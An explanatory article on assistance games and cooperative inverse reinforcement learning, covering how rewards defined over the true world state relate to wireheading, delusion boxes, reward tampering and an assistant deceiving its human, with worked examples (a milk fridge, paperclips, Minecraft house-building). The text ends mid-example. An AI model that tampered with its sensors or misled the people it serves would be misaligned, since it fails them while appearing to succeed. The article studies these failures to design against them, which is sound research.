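# How assistance games define the human's reward over the true state of the world

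## What an assistance game is, and what it means for reward to depend on the state

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who act in the same world and share one reward function, a rule that scores what happens. Only the person knows the rule, so the assistant has to learn what the person wants while helping. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use the model to study how an assistant should behave when nobody has specified its goal in advance. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published in 2016.

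In CIRL and most of the work that builds on it, the reward function takes the state of the world as its input, not what the person sees or believes. Much of the reasoning behind such rewards predates assistance games and comes from a worry about AI systems that could deceive their own sensors.

### A fridge, a camera and a carton of milk

In this example, the assistant is a household robot whose job is to make sure its owner, Marta, has milk for her coffee at breakfast. The state, written s, is the complete description of the modelled world at one moment. Here it covers whether the fridge holds drinkable milk, whether an empty carton is on the shelf, and whether anything blocks the lens of the camera inside the fridge. The assistant's actions, written a, include buying milk, opening the fridge to check, taping a photograph of a milk carton over the lens, and doing nothing.

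A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for choosing actions over time. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s, the world moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the reward function returns a number. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

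An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent sees s. The robot sees only a camera image, so its situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation o that may leave much of the state out. It then needs a belief b, a probability distribution over states given everything it has observed and done so far. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

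b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all earlier states s gives the predicted probability of each state the action could have led to. The factor in front raises the weight of states in which the new observation was likely.

Suppose the camera cannot tell a full carton from an empty one, and Marta's son puts empty cartons back, so one in five cartons on that shelf is empty. When the camera shows a carton, the assistant's belief that there is milk is 0.8. If the assistant has taped the photograph over the lens, the camera shows a carton whatever the fridge contains, so the factor P(o | s′) is the same with or without milk. If the assistant has kept a record of covering the lens, the picture therefore doesn't change its belief.

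### Four things a reward function can take as its input

Suppose the human's reward is 10 for having milk at breakfast, minus 3 for buying it, 1 for taping up the photograph and 0.5 for opening the door. On one evening, the assistant knows that the fridge is empty and the lens is clear. On another, the camera shows a carton and the assistant is 80 percent sure that the fridge contains milk.

| Input to the reward function | Rule for the 10 points | First evening: best action | Second evening: best action |
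| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current observation | The camera shows a carton | Tape up the photograph (9; buying gives 7) | Do nothing (10) |
| Whole history | The camera shows a carton and the assistant has never covered the lens | Buy milk (7; taping gives −1) | Do nothing (10) |
| Belief | The assistant's belief in milk is above 75 percent | Buy milk (7; taping gives −1) | Do nothing (10; checking gives 8.9) |
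| True state | There is milk | Buy milk (7; taping gives −1) | Open the door, then buy if needed (8.9; doing nothing gives 8) |

The first evening separates the image rule from the other three. The second is more interesting because nobody has tampered with anything, yet the assistant still leaves the door shut under three of the four rules. Under the belief rule, looking can only lower the total, because the assistant's belief is already above the threshold and one time in five it would find an empty carton and have to go to the shop. Under the state rule, looking is worthwhile. The total is 9.5 points with probability 0.8 and 6.5 with probability 0.2, which averages 8.9, compared with the 8 expected from trusting the camera.

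The two middle rows depend on the particular rule. A history rule could require that the assistant has opened the door and seen milk, though the designer would then have to foresee every way the image could fail to match the fridge's contents. A belief rule that gave 10 times the probability of milk would produce the same choices on both evenings as a reward based on the true state, because an assistant with a state-based reward cannot look up the true state either. It chooses the action that maximises Σ b(s) R(s), the reward averaged over its belief. Basing the reward on the state gives the assistant a reason to correct that belief, but does not itself make it correct.

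### Why researchers moved from observations to states

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what very capable agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. They imagined a delusion box, a program between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can reprogram the box at every step, and the box can replace any observation from the world.

Suppose an agent maximises a reward signal that arrives through those sensors. Let P be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than P, because the box, if it exists, can deliver a reward of 1 forever. Honest work is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even assuming it earns full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore prefers the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner.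 For example, an agent that expects an average of 0.5 from honest work switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of having one.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for an agent whose goal is a pattern of observations and for one that tries to predict its inputs, which can feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent built to seek knowledge did not use the box constantly, because inputs it wrote itself rule out no hypotheses about the world outside. The paper supports these results with arguments, mostly short of formal proof, and its agents are idealisations that no computer could run. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) ran a very small version with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. Their reward-maximising agent always picked a state in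 which the sensor reported the maximum.

This is usually called wireheading, which means producing the signal that stands for success without the success itself. Here, the signal is the assistant's own. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies it as tampering with the input of the reward function, and illustrates it with a gridworld, a toy environment of square tiles. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring only diamonds into a goal area. It can see only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. Another tile on the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like the photograph over the lens in the example of Marta's fridge, and the fake diamond then travels with the agent. The agent scores highest by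 visiting that tile until all four visible squares show diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) calls maximising such a function observation-utility maximisation. It also proposes agents that hold a pool of possible utility functions and shift probability among them as evidence comes in. Such an agent already resembles the assistant in an assistance game. Everitt and colleagues observe that a history-based reward can always rule out input tampering if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, since the reward can be given only for that policy's exact actions. In the gridworld, the agent would be rewarded only if it stepped up, stepped right and stopped. They add that a designer who knew that much could program the actions directly. A useful history-based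 reward has to reward success reached by routes the designer did not think of, and that is hard when the agent can alter the observations in the history.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a different remedy. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. A description supplied by the designer, such as "John Smith is healthy", then identifies a variable in that model, and the utility function scores the agent's estimate of that variable. In one of the paper's two worked examples, the world contains a bit that holds its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matched the bit. If it keeps observing the bit, it matches on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. Switching on its delusion box would hide the bit and lower the average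 to 0.5, so the agent leaves the box off.

Hibbard lists several limits to the argument. The agent protects its senses because it needs them to predict, so in a fully deterministic world it would put no extra value on observing once it had an accurate model. The designer's description may also match nothing in the learned model, or match the wrong thing. And a model can be wrong about far simpler matters than wireheading. Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer.

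If the reward depends on what the agent believes, the agent can also increase it by rewriting its own model, much as it could by putting a photograph over the lens. Even retraining that isn't meant to influence the reward can cause problems. One model might encode 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), so an unchanged reward function would treat it as confidence in the second state. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no incentive to influence its future models if it plans as though its present model will go on choosing its actions, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through those actions. They derive this from a causal diagram, which can establish that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. They left testing the designs in working systems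 as a next step. The result also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the intended task, because the reward function still has to interpret the belief correctly, and the belief can contain only what the history reveals.

Both remedies are substitutes for something no agent can have. Hibbard says outright that utility would ideally come from the actual state of the environment, and that this is impossible. As a definition of the goal, though, the state is available, and Everitt and Hutter proved for the case of a single action what it buys. They split the state into an inner part, here written w, and the condition of the agent's reward sensor. If the utility function u depends on w alone, the value of an action a is

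V(a) = Σ B(w | a) u(w)

where B is the agent's probability for each inner state after the action. The condition of the sensor has dropped out of the sum, so interfering with it earns nothing. They compare the two designs to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions. A reward maximiser would enter it, and an agent with a utility function over states would not.

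The condition on u matters because a camera image is also part of the world, and a complete description of the kitchen includes what the camera is showing. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that scores each state by what the sensor reports in that state. This is a valid function of the state, but an agent that maximises it will deceive itself as readily as the reward maximiser. So saying that the reward depends on the state rules out very little unless we also specify which parts of the state it depends on. A modeller can turn the first row of the table into a state-based rule just by including the camera image in s.

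### Fooling the camera and fooling Marta

Putting a photograph over the lens fools only the camera, and Marta still finds no milk when she opens the fridge at breakfast. The assistant could also take an empty carton from the recycling and put it on the shelf. Marta would see the carton before bed and stop worrying, but the assistant's own belief about the milk would not change, because it has a record of putting the empty carton there.

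The papers discussed so far are about the first kind of deception, and some of the reassurance they offer does not apply to the second. Everitt and colleagues point out that when the agent and the reward function share one camera, tampering with it blinds the agent to things it may need to know later. That drawback disappears if the reward function has its own camera. Marta's eyes are a separate camera of this kind. If she rates the assistant each evening by what she sees in the fridge, the empty carton earns the assistant a good rating without depriving it of any information.

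If the reward is for actual milk, the carton brings no reward by itself. The assistant might still gain by shaping what Marta sees, because her view affects what she does next or what the assistant can learn from her. A single-agent model can't represent this possibility because it involves two players.

### From a hidden goal to a shared game

So far the assistant has known that Marta wants milk. Now suppose she wants either oat milk or cow's milk, and the assistant does not know which. This unknown determines her reward function and is called the reward parameter, written θ.

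The assistant can learn θ by watching Marta. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses planning by starting with observed actions and inferring a reward function that would explain them. This requires an assumption about how wants produce actions. A common assumption is that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are more likely but she sometimes makes mistakes. If the milk Marta prefers is worth 2 to her and the other is worth 0, she pours the one she prefers with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 percent, and otherwise pours the other by mistake. An assistant that starts at even odds and sees her pour oat milk once should be 88 percent confident that she prefers it, and 98 percent confident after seeing her pour it a second morning.

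To help a person, a robot must do more than learn their reward function. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that infers a person's rewards from their morning routine and then naively maximises them as its own. The robot washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee, but the person would like it to make coffee while they wash their face.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models assistance as a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which a person and an assistant take turns acting. At the start of each episode, the person has a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to reach. The assistant observes the full state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. Rewards are defined from the person's point of view, and the assistant's objective is to maximize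 their total. Fern and colleagues published the core of this model in 2007 under the same title, as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state is the person's goal.

The model can also be seen as a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, all with the same states. The assistant is placed in one of them at random and isn't told which. If it knew the goal, it would have an ordinary planning problem. Without that knowledge, the problem is very hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the world itself contains no randomness. Problems in this class are believed to need far more computing time than is practical. The hard cases are unusual, though, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. Fern and colleagues also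 studied a restricted version in which the person recognises and accepts useful help, and useless help does no damage. In that version, a simple short-sighted rule comes close to the performance of an assistant that knows the goal from the start, and for one variant the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. They also tested approximate methods with people in two game-like tasks, and on predicting which folder a computer user is trying to reach. The assistant substantially reduced the user's effort in all three.

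In the hidden-goal model, Fern and colleagues write the person's policy into the problem as a fixed habit, which need not be a good one. An assistance game instead makes the person a second player, whose policy is part of the solution. Marta knows that the robot is watching, so she may hold the oat carton up to its camera or leave the empty one on the counter as a hint. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), which traces assistance games back to both hidden-goal processes and CIRL, describes such teaching, and the assistant's learning from it, as emerging from playing the game well, without a designer adding them. But the assistant can no longer interpret an action in isolation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the change in the assistant's belief about the goal after an action depends on the person's entire policy, because the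 policy determines how likely that action was under each goal.

The early models also assume that the person and the helper both see the complete state of the world. In *NOPA* (2023), a method for robots that help around the house, the helper's reward is the probability that the current state satisfies the person's goal, minus the cost of the helper's action. Only the goal is hidden, a setup *NOPA* describes as common in work on assistance with unknown goals. Fern and colleagues made the same assumption for simplicity and thought it would be easy to relax. Under this assumption, an empty carton on the shelf can't mislead Marta or the assistant, because both know it is empty.

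## Paperclips, staples and Minecraft buildings: games in which both players see everything

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which the human and the assistant both see the full state. The definition has eight items, and both players know the same things about all of them, except that only the human observes the reward parameter θ.

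| Item | What it is | Who knows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | The set of world states s | Both players observe the current state at every step |
| A_H | The actions a_H open to the human | Both, and the assistant sees each action the human takes |
| A_A | The actions a_A open to the assistant | Both, and the human sees each action the assistant takes |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Both |
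| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters θ | Both know the set, but only the human observes the true θ |
| R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) | The shared reward for one step | Both know the formula, but the assistant lacks the θ it needs to evaluate it |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter | Both |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less | Both |

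At the start, a state and a θ are sampled from P₀, and the human learns θ. At each step, both players observe the state and choose their actions at the same time. Both then receive the reward and see each other's actions, and the next state is sampled. The optimal policy pair consists of one policy for each player and maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

The reward function has four inputs. In Marta's kitchen, s describes what is in the fridge, a_H might be pouring a glass, a_A might be a trip to the shop, and θ is her preference for oat milk or cow's milk. Including the actions lets the reward account for effort and expense. None of the inputs represents what Marta has looked at, what she believes is in the fridge or how she feels about it. θ does describe what she wants, but it is drawn at random once and never changes, so it can't reflect a discovery or a disappointment.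 Her beliefs affect which action she chooses, but pouring the oat milk earns the same reward whether she does it knowingly or by mistake.

The assistant's policy is chosen to achieve a high total reward, but the assistant doesn't observe the rewards. In the formal definition, the policy's input is the history of states and actions, which doesn't include rewards. If it did, the assistant could often work out θ from one or two of them. So the model contains no reward signal for the assistant to tamper with, even through a delusion box like Ring and Orseau's. The assistant learns about θ from the prior and from what the human does.

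In CIRL, both players observe the state s, so what the human perceives always matches what is true. Suppose one version of Marta has a world-based preference, a preference about how things are, and wants milk in the fridge. Another has a perception-based preference, a preference about what she perceives, and wants to see milk in the fridge. The two rewards are equal in every situation the game can reach, so a designer couldn't tell from any of the assistant's behaviour which reward it was serving.

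### Two items that say what the next ninety should be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant sees what the human made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human knows θ, but the assistant initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

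The game is easiest to solve from the end. Because the assistant will learn nothing more after its turn and the reward is linear in θ, only the mean m of its belief about θ matters. It expects a reward of 90m from making only paperclips, 90(1 − m) from making only staples and 50 from making 50 of each. It should make paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9 and 50 of each in between. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in every game in which the human demonstrates first and the assistant then acts alone, the assistant does best by treating the mean θ as the true one.

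A human who ignores the assistant makes two paperclips whenever θ is above one half and two staples whenever it is below, because two paperclips bring 2θ, two staples bring 2(1 − θ), and one of each brings 1. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator behaves this way. An assistant that makes the same assumption and sees two paperclips concludes that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75, and makes 90 more paperclips. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 more staples. It makes the mixed batch only after seeing one of each, which this human would produce only if θ were exactly one half.

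A human who knows how the assistant will respond can add up both turns before choosing.

| Human makes | Assistant then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.52 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 44.16 |

Making two paperclips is the best choice only when 92θ exceeds 51, or θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). Making two staples is best only when 92(1 − θ) exceeds 51, or θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). Between these values, the human should make one of each. At θ = 0.52, making one of each yields 0.04 less than making two paperclips on the human's own turn, but 3.2 more on the assistant's.

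The assistant has no reason to change its responses when the human adopts these thresholds. If the human makes one of each item, the assistant now infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of one half, so the mixed batch is worth 50 and each alternative is worth 45. If the human makes two paperclips, the mean is about 0.78, and making 90 paperclips is still best. The two strategies are therefore best responses to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use them to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach an assistant that expects expert demonstrations.

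In this game the advantage is small. It exists only for the 11 percent of θ values between the thresholds, and it raises the average total over all values from 69 to about 69.3. The differences were much larger in a simulation from the same paper. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half of the time. The robot then estimated the reward from that path by inverse reinforcement learning and acted alone for the other half. When three features determined the reward, a robot that learned from expert demonstrations scored 11.3 points less than one that knew θ, while a robot that learned from demonstrations chosen to teach scored 0.2 points less. With ten features, the gaps were 16.1 and 4.3. In one example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas on the map.

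In the office-supplies game, the reward depends on the number of paperclips and staples, whether or not anyone sees them. At θ = 0.52, the 50 staples in the mixed batch are worth 24 points, even if the assistant locks them in a cupboard that the human never opens. A convincing photograph of 50 staples is worth nothing. CIRL does let the human see the stock, since it is part of s, but removing that observation would change none of the numbers above because the human makes no decision after the assistant's turn.

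The thresholds depend on a shared code, though, and other codes are possible. If the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips, and the assistant understands this, neither player can do better by switching alone, and the average total falls only to about 68.3. The players can lose far more if they use different codes. With θ = 0.9, a human using the natural code makes two paperclips to ask for more, but an assistant using the reversed code responds with 90 staples, for a total of 10.8 points when 82.8 were available. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) found the same weakness in a game where the person is still learning which option is best. Strategies that use actions purely as messages can be optimal in that game, but can do arbitrarily badly when the two sides encode and decode differently.

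An optimal policy pair describes what two players could achieve if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ. The 2016 paper doesn't explain how they would reach such an agreement. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues address this in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). Their players repeat a game with the same structure as the one about office supplies, in which the assistant sees only the human's action before responding. The researchers measure success by assistance regret, the gap between the reward the players collect and what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight, and give the first provably efficient algorithms for learning to play such games. The human's θ may differ from round to round, as long as the sequence is fixed before play begins. They also prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn if the preferences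 can adapt to what happens in the game.

### Why a game for two reduces to a problem for one

Finding an optimal policy pair looks much harder than solving an ordinary POMDP, which has only one agent. When several agents share a reward but see different things, each has to reason about what the others might have seen. This general problem, a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

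Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL avoids this difficulty. They imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the human a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible θ. For example, Marta's rule might be to pour oat milk if she prefers it and otherwise to leave the carton alone. Marta applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees what she did and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ.

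The coordinator is a single agent with a single planning problem. For any policy pair in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The only thing it can't see is the reward parameter θ, so each hidden state of its problem combines a world state with a value of θ, giving |S|·|Θ| hidden states. A kitchen with 1,000 states and two possible preferences has 2,000 hidden states.

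This count holds only if θ is everything the human knows privately. Suppose that each morning Marta also saw one of two possible things in the fridge, and the assistant didn't see which. Her best action might depend on the whole series of observations, so the coordinator's rules would have to cover every possible series, and its hidden state would have to include the one she actually saw. After 20 mornings there would be more than a million possible series, and the 2,000 hidden states would have become about two billion. Private observations by the assistant would have the same effect. The assumption that both players see s therefore makes the coordinator's problem in CIRL much smaller, whether or not it is realistic.

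It follows that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state, the assistant's belief about θ and, for the human, θ itself. Work on assistance still relies on this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that, because both players know the prior, either can compute the assistant's belief for any human policy. So the human can plan what the assistant will believe after each possible action, much as the human did with the two paperclips.

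The coordinator's problem can still be very large. There are |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules for the human, one for each way of assigning an action to every θ, and each can be paired with any of the assistant's |A_A| actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the factor |A_H|^|Θ| by using the human's full information. A plan for the assistant specifies how it would respond to each human action. Since the human sees the state and knows θ, the planner can calculate what each action is worth to a human with that θ and keep only the best, instead of searching through the rules. The result is still optimal.

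The method was tested on a cooking game in which the human wants one of several dishes and both players add ingredients. With two ingredients, each player has three options at every step, including adding nothing. The coordinator therefore has 27 combinations of a rule and an action to choose from when there are two recipes, and 2,187 when there are six. The standard exact method took 395 seconds with three recipes and ran out of memory with four. The new method took a ninth of a second with three recipes and a third of a second with six.

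In a larger version, where the dish is a sandwich or tomato soup, the optimal human prepares tomatoes immediately if the dish is soup and does nothing for a turn if it is a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would waste a turn by waiting, but here adding bread or meat could leave the assistant unsure, because both dishes contain them. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always produced the right dish, while an assistant that assumed the human was cooking alone failed up to half the time. The humans in these games were simulated, but a pilot study, which Malik and colleagues call very preliminary, gave some early signs that real people also teach this way.

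### When the human's behaviour is fixed

Malik and colleagues' method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as their choices still depend on how the assistant will respond. Another approach is to assume a fixed human policy, as in Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, and find only the assistant's best response to it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP.

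If π_H(a_H | s, θ) is the probability that a person with preference θ takes action a_H in state s, then the assistant faces a world that moves according to

P(s′, a_H | s, θ, a_A) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A)

Its hidden state is again the pair (s, θ), and it learns about θ from each human action:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) b(θ)

This is the milk calculation from Marta's kitchen, except that a general human policy replaces the Boltzmann-rational one. The assistant no longer needs decision rules for the human, and it can still gather information. Shah and colleagues argue that this is an advantage over reward learning, which first estimates a reward function and then optimises it. Because a single policy covers both learning and acting, a robot that doesn't know which milk Marta wants can brew the coffee first and see which carton she reaches for.

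When the human's policy is fixed, the human no longer responds to the assistant's strategy. Hadfield-Menell therefore treats this as a separate model, called an assistance POMDP. In the office-supplies game, fixing the human as someone who acts alone gives the assistant's best response to that person, but the human never discovers that making one paperclip and one staple would be better at θ = 0.52. The assistant's inferences also depend on the assumed policy, π_H. If π_H is wrong, the assistant will use the wrong likelihoods even when it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

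### Houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a simulated version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. A human and an assistant share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Both can move, place blocks and break them, but only the human knows which house to build.

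The reward parameter θ is the finished house, written as the block that belongs at every location. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. The reward uses the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the current state into the goal:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct placement or breakage therefore earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, which would penalise correct moves, but its description of the rewards makes the intended order clear. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. This means an assistant can't gain reward by breaking a correct block and putting it back, unlike the vacuum robot in a well-known textbook example, which is rewarded for cleaning and so repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt.

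Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human and tried to train an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The original version contributed 0 percent of the goal, and the best of the modified versions, which rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, contributed 7 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change abandons the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

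Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the system that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score, but an assistant that doesn't know θ can predict neither the human's next move nor the reward. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network with four outputs:

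- the probability of each assistant action,
- the expected future reward,
- the likely block at every location in the goal,
- the human's likely next action.

The search simulates an assistant action, samples a human response from the fourth output, and scores the result by averaging the reward over possible goals, weighted by the probabilities from the third output. This average is the belief-weighted reward Σ b(θ) R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), with a learned approximation in place of an exact Bayesian belief. In training, the simulator supplies the true θ afterwards, so the network's predictions can be compared with the actual house.

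With the same human model, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 percent of the house. The human placed or broke blocks 158 times, down from 200, and the pair finished 80 percent of the house, compared with 71 percent for the human model alone. The assistant did just as well at test time using only the trained network, without search, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

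#### The choice of human model

The fixed human policy determines what the assistant learns, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such policies. Two were trained by reinforcement learning, on the assumption that people pursue the reward more or less optimally, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Both finished nearly the whole house within five minutes, when real people had finished 42 percent, and predicted people's individual actions badly. Three others imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. They predicted actions much better but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The last three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those that are likely under the imitation model. The version Laidlaw and colleagues chose had finished 75 percent of the house after ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for people.

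Laidlaw and colleagues define the game so that the human's policy can depend only on the state and θ. They cite the 2016 work for the claim that this loses nothing, but in that work's result the human's policy also depends on the assistant's belief. A person who is teaching, for example, has good reason to stop once the assistant has understood. In practice, they found that a human model with a memory of earlier steps predicted people better, so they used one.

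#### Results against other assistants and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained much as companies train language models. The first learned to predict human building moves without seeing the goal, and acted when its confidence was high, rather like a code-completion tool. The second started from that network and learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With the piKL human, these assistants built 2 to 3 percent of the house and saved the human about five actions. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26 percent and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179.

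In a study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper, in random order. They weren't told anything about their helpers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. After the person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others of the same kind.

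### Can this assistant gain by deceiving?

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an assistant to produce responses that people rate highly. People sometimes rate failures highly because they look like successes, so this training can encourage deception. They argue that assistance games remove this incentive because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward rather than on feedback.

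Because the reward is defined over the true state of the world, a wall with the wrong blocks inside it loses points however good it looks from the front. An assistant's action earns no reward if it changes only what the human sees and doesn't affect what the human does afterwards.

We can't learn much more than this from the Minecraft results, because almost nothing was hidden from the human. At every step, the human model receives the block at every location, the block that belongs there, both players' positions and a record of who last changed each block, so a mistake in the back wall is as visible to it as one beside the front door. The people in the study could display the goal as a transparent blueprint over the world. They saw the game on a screen, so a wall could presumably have hidden a wrong block from them for a while, but the study didn't measure whether that happened or what the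 assistant did about it. The assistant had trained with a human model that sees the whole grid, so it had no chance to learn that some mistakes are harder to notice than others.

If the reward in this game instead measured how close the building *looks* to the goal, as judged by the human model, it would be identical to the current reward, because that model sees every block. The assistants trained on the two rewards would also be identical, so the perception-based reward would produce no more deception than the one based on the true state. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not train an assistant by RLHF for comparison. They explain that RLHF usually involves a single agent, and that people would find it hard to rate individual moves, such as a step to the left, out of context. Their baselines learned by imitation, so none of the assistants in the experiments had the incentive to deceive that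 they say assistance games remove.

Besides removing a motive to mislead the human, CIRL leaves the assistant no private fact to conceal. The human knows the state, θ and everything both players have done, which includes everything the assistant knows about the world. When the human sees less than the assistant, misleading the human can earn the assistant more reward, even if the reward depends on the true state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* constructs such cases.

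The program running the Minecraft game stored the whole grid and the true goal, so it could calculate the edit distance exactly, which is rarely possible outside simulations. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. A language model would play a user with a task, and a second model, given a description of the task, would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score. They claim only that this would create "less incentive for deception", which is more cautious than what they say about assistance games in general. The caution is justified because the judge has to infer from the conversation what was done, so its verdict is more like the camera image in Marta's fridge, which is evidence about the true state, than like the state itself.

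They also suggest a coding assistant whose goal is a set of tests that the finished program should pass. If some of the tests are hidden from the user, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice. More of the reward then depends on things the user can't see, and it matches what the program does more closely, although a bug that none of the tests catches still wouldn't lower it.

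## A patient who would rather not know: what a reward over states cannot express

Anton has been tested for an untreatable illness. He puts the chance that he has it at 0.3, and he would rather not learn the result. His assistant has read it and can tell him or keep quiet. Whatever Anton hears, he will keep the same job, see the same friends and take no medicine. This example and its numbers are invented.

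CIRL can't represent this situation, because both players see the state and Anton would know the result from the start. Representing it requires a partially observable assistance game (POAG), in which each player may see only part of the state. But if the reward still depends only on whether Anton is ill, it can't express the difference between him and a patient who is desperate to know.

### Telling him is worth exactly zero

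Suppose the reward is −10 if Anton is ill and 0 if he is well. If the assistant keeps quiet, Anton's expected reward is 0.3 · (−10) + 0.7 · 0 = −3. If the assistant tells him, his expected reward becomes −10 if he learns that he is ill, which has probability 0.3, and 0 if he learns that he is well, which has probability 0.7. The average is again −3.

Other numbers would give the same tie. Let b_o be Anton's belief after he hears the message o. Then

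Σ_o P(o) Σ_s b_o(s) R(s) = Σ_s R(s) Σ_o P(o) b_o(s) = Σ_s b(s) R(s)

The second step uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the beliefs a person might end up with, weighted by probability, average out to the belief they started with. Expected state reward is linear in the belief, so its average stays the same too. If speaking reduces the assistant's reward by 0.01, it keeps quiet, even with the desperate patient.

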